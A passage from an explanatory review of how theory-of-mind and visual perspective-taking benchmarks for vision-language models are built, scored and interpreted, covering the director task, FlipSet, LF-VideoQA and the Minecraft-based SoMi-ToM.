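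FlipSet's geometry is also doubtful. According to Wang and colleagues, the card stands upright and the monkey faces its back. Someone behind an upright card would see a blank side or, if the print showed through, a mirror image in which "d" becomes "b". The answer key instead rotates the string by 180 degrees, so that "d" becomes "p", as if the card lay flat. A model that treated the card as upright might find no correct option and choose the string as printed. This mismatch can't explain the poor rotation scores, though, because the rotation task doesn't depend on where the monkey is.

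### Turning the figure by degrees

A half turn is also the easiest rotation to get right without working out the other person's view, because a model can learn that 6 becomes 9 and left becomes right. *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (Prunty, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varies the angle, using pictures of a room seen from above, with letters or digits on the floor and a person facing any direction. In pilot tests, models couldn't tell where the person was looking, so the researchers added an arrow to show the line of sight.

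Prunty and colleagues tested four OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025. On Level 1 questions, o3 was right about 75% of the time whichever way the person faced. On Level 2 questions about how a symbol looks, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 82% when the person's view was close to the viewer's to 7% when it was nearly opposite, as would happen if the model always reported its own view. The reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, did better when the two views nearly matched or were nearly opposite than when they were in between. They take this as a sign of a mirroring rule, since a model that rotated the scene should not do worse at 90 degrees than at 180. When a question required both the person's left and right and the look of the symbol, even o3's accuracy fell from 77% to 31% as the views diverged.

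### The director task

In these tests, the model reports what someone sees. In the director task, which psychologists developed for people, it has to use that information to follow an instruction. A participant and a director stand on opposite sides of a set of shelves, and some compartments have backs that block the director's view. The director asks for "the small candle". The smallest candle is in a blocked compartment, so the director must mean the smallest candle that both can see.

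Prunty and colleagues gave the same four models a version with a four-by-four grid. On instructions with words such as "topmost" or "leftmost", o3 chose correctly 97% of the time when the director could see every matching object, but 37% when some were hidden from the director. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 45% to 13%. Scores were higher when the grid was written out as text, but the pattern was similar, so misreading the picture is not the main cause of the drop.

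A model that takes the hidden object may not know what the director can see, or may know but not use that knowledge. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested these two abilities with separate prompts. They showed nine models 12 scenes in which a partition hid one block from the director. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models correctly listed the blocks the director could see 71% of the time but moved the right block only 12% of the time. Seven of the nine never moved the right block, while Gemini 3.0 Pro always did. When a single prompt asked for the blocks the director could see and then for the move, correct moves rose to 59%. This looks like the gap in SimpleToM, where models correctly answered that Mary was unaware of the mould but predicted that she would report it. A reminder also helped there.

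### When asking changes the choice

*Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, found the opposite effect. It used 160 scenes with three or four numbered blocks, in which a partition hid the largest block from the director. The director says "move the largest block", and the model has to say which number it will move. A second, longer prompt is identical except that it first asks which blocks the director can see. Each model answered each prompt 800 times at medium reasoning effort. The table gives the percentage of replies that chose the hidden block. For the last column, the longer prompt also said that the director doesn't know about the hidden block and refers only to visible ones.

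| Model | Request only | With the question about what the director sees | With the question and the added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 14 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 7 | 53 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 4 | 92 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5 | 82 | 2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 25 | 42 | 3 |
| Muse Glimmer-30B | 21 | 20 | 18 |

The question did not affect Grok 4.6 either, and GPT-6 Astra, which received only the longer prompt, chose the hidden block in 2 of its 800 replies. The affected models usually listed the visible blocks correctly and then chose the one they had left out.

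Asking what the director sees also increased hidden-block choices when the question came after the request, by 19 to 63 points on the three GPT models tested for this. Asking how many blocks were on the table changed the GPT models' choices by at most about 5 points, so not just any extra question has this effect. When the request was to say which block the director *means*, asking what the director sees made almost no difference.

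Guo and colleagues think that the extra question changes how the model reads the request. People who have just answered a question about their relationship may take a following question about their life as a whole to mean everything except the relationship. Similarly, a model that has just described the director's view may take "Which number will you move?" as a question about its own view. Qwen3.8-27B's reasoning before it answered supports this, since it picked the largest block in the model's own view in 39% of cases with the extra question and 12% without. The GPT models' reasoning wasn't available, but they chose the hidden block less often when the request was reworded to ask which number the director wants them to move.

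It isn't clear why asking helped in the earlier study and hurt in this one. Guo and colleagues mention differences in the labels, scenes and wording. Reasoning may matter too. Without the extra question, GPT-5.5 never moved the right block in the earlier test, where it answered without reasoning, but it moved the right block 93% of the time under the equivalent prompt in the later test.

For test design, it matters more that the choice changed at all than which way it changed. If a benchmark asks in one prompt what someone sees and what to do about it, the prompt itself may cause a model to report correctly but act wrongly. The remedy is to ask for the action on its own as well and publish both scores. A designer can also state what the director's words refer to, which rules out the possibility that the director means something they can't currently see. But that sentence tells the model which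 blocks to consider, so a correct choice is weaker evidence that it would have taken the director's view into account unprompted. Some ambiguity also remains. With the sentence added, the six GPT models tested still chose the intended block in only 53% to 96% of replies, and most of their other choices were the visible block with the largest *number* on it.

### Who witnessed what in a film

A still picture shows one moment and usually one observer. In a film, characters come and go, and what each of them knows depends on all the scenes they were in. GridToM keeps this manageable with a simple rule that a closed door blocks everything behind it. Real films have no such rule, so someone has to decide who noticed each event.

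For *LF-VideoQA*, a language model, Qwen3.5-27B, did this from the screenplays of 94 films released since 2023. It split each scene into single actions and lines of dialogue and listed who took part in each and who witnessed it. Then it went through the film once for every character, recording at each scene:

- what the character saw or heard
- what others told the character, and whether the character believed it
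- what the character inferred
- which of the character's beliefs were false, and which the character revised

The next scene started from the updated record. In *Sinners*, for example, Sammie sees Stack with Mary in a back room but says only that Stack is busy, and Smoke, Delta Slim and Annie all believe him. Smoke learns the truth a minute later, when he sees Mary feeding. Delta Slim learns it when Mary runs past him, and Annie only when Stack dies. Within less than two minutes of film, a question about what a character believes has a different answer for each of them.

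A second model wrote 6,327 questions from these records and checked every claim in the answers against the screenplay. Answers are free text, and the main score is recall, the share of the required claims that an answer contains. Qwen3.6, an open-weight model, had the following recall with different versions of the film:

| What the model received | Recall (%) |
|---|---|
| Screenplay | 47 |
| Subtitles only | 15 |
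| Video without sound | 9 |
| Video without sound, plus subtitles | 28 |

The difference between the first and last rows suggests that much of the problem is identifying the events in the film. The model received one frame every five seconds, so it could easily miss a glimpse into a back room. But even with the screenplay, from which the answers were made, it left out half of the required claims.

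That remaining half is hard to interpret, because all the questions concern what characters believe or how they came to believe it. Without matched questions about what happened, the test can't distinguish a model that lost track of the plot from one that followed the plot but not the characters' beliefs. False beliefs don't seem to be the main obstacle, since Qwen3.6 scored 61% on false-belief questions with the screenplay, compared with 50% overall, on a measure that combines recall with precision. The answer key is also imperfect. Two people checked 150 of the questions, and both judged the facts supported for only 80% of the claims.

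### Taking part in the scene

The observer can also be the model itself. *SoMi-ToM* (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) had three AI agents work together in the video game Minecraft on 35 tasks, such as building two boats. In 15 of the tasks, one agent secretly tried to delay the others. When an agent collects wood or makes a tool, the game reports the result only to that agent, so the others must rely on what they see and what that agent tells them.

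The benchmark has two parts, which resemble an observer-limited and an omniscient description. In the first, the model takes the role of one agent. It gets that agent's screenshots, game messages and conversation, and must say what materials that agent or another agent has. In the second, it watches a video of the whole task, with everyone's messages in the subtitles, and answers questions about the agents' goals and actions. All questions have three answer options.

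| | Questions | People (%) | Models, average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person, own materials | 350 | 92 | 55 |
| First person, another agent's materials | 700 | 89 | 48 |
| Third person, goals and actions | 175 | 93 | 67 |

The first-person averages are for models reasoning step by step, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier. The two parts ask different things, so the lower first-person scores don't show that a limited view is harder for models. Many first-person questions require arithmetic, such as subtracting the planks used to make a crafting table, and models often got this wrong even for their own materials.

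Another common mistake was to treat an announcement as a result. If an agent said it would collect three logs and later mentioned having two, models often still counted three, failing to update on something the observer had heard. If the agent never mentioned the shortfall, a teammate could reasonably believe it had three logs, but the answer key, which Fan and colleagues based on the game's inventory, would list two. The benchmark therefore doesn't test false beliefs, even though its questions ask "What materials or tools do you believe" the other agent has. It could be adapted to do so, since the game already controls which agent receives each message. A second key could be based only on what one agent saw and the messages it received. The questions on which the two keys differ would then show whether a model tracks that agent's beliefs or the actual inventory.
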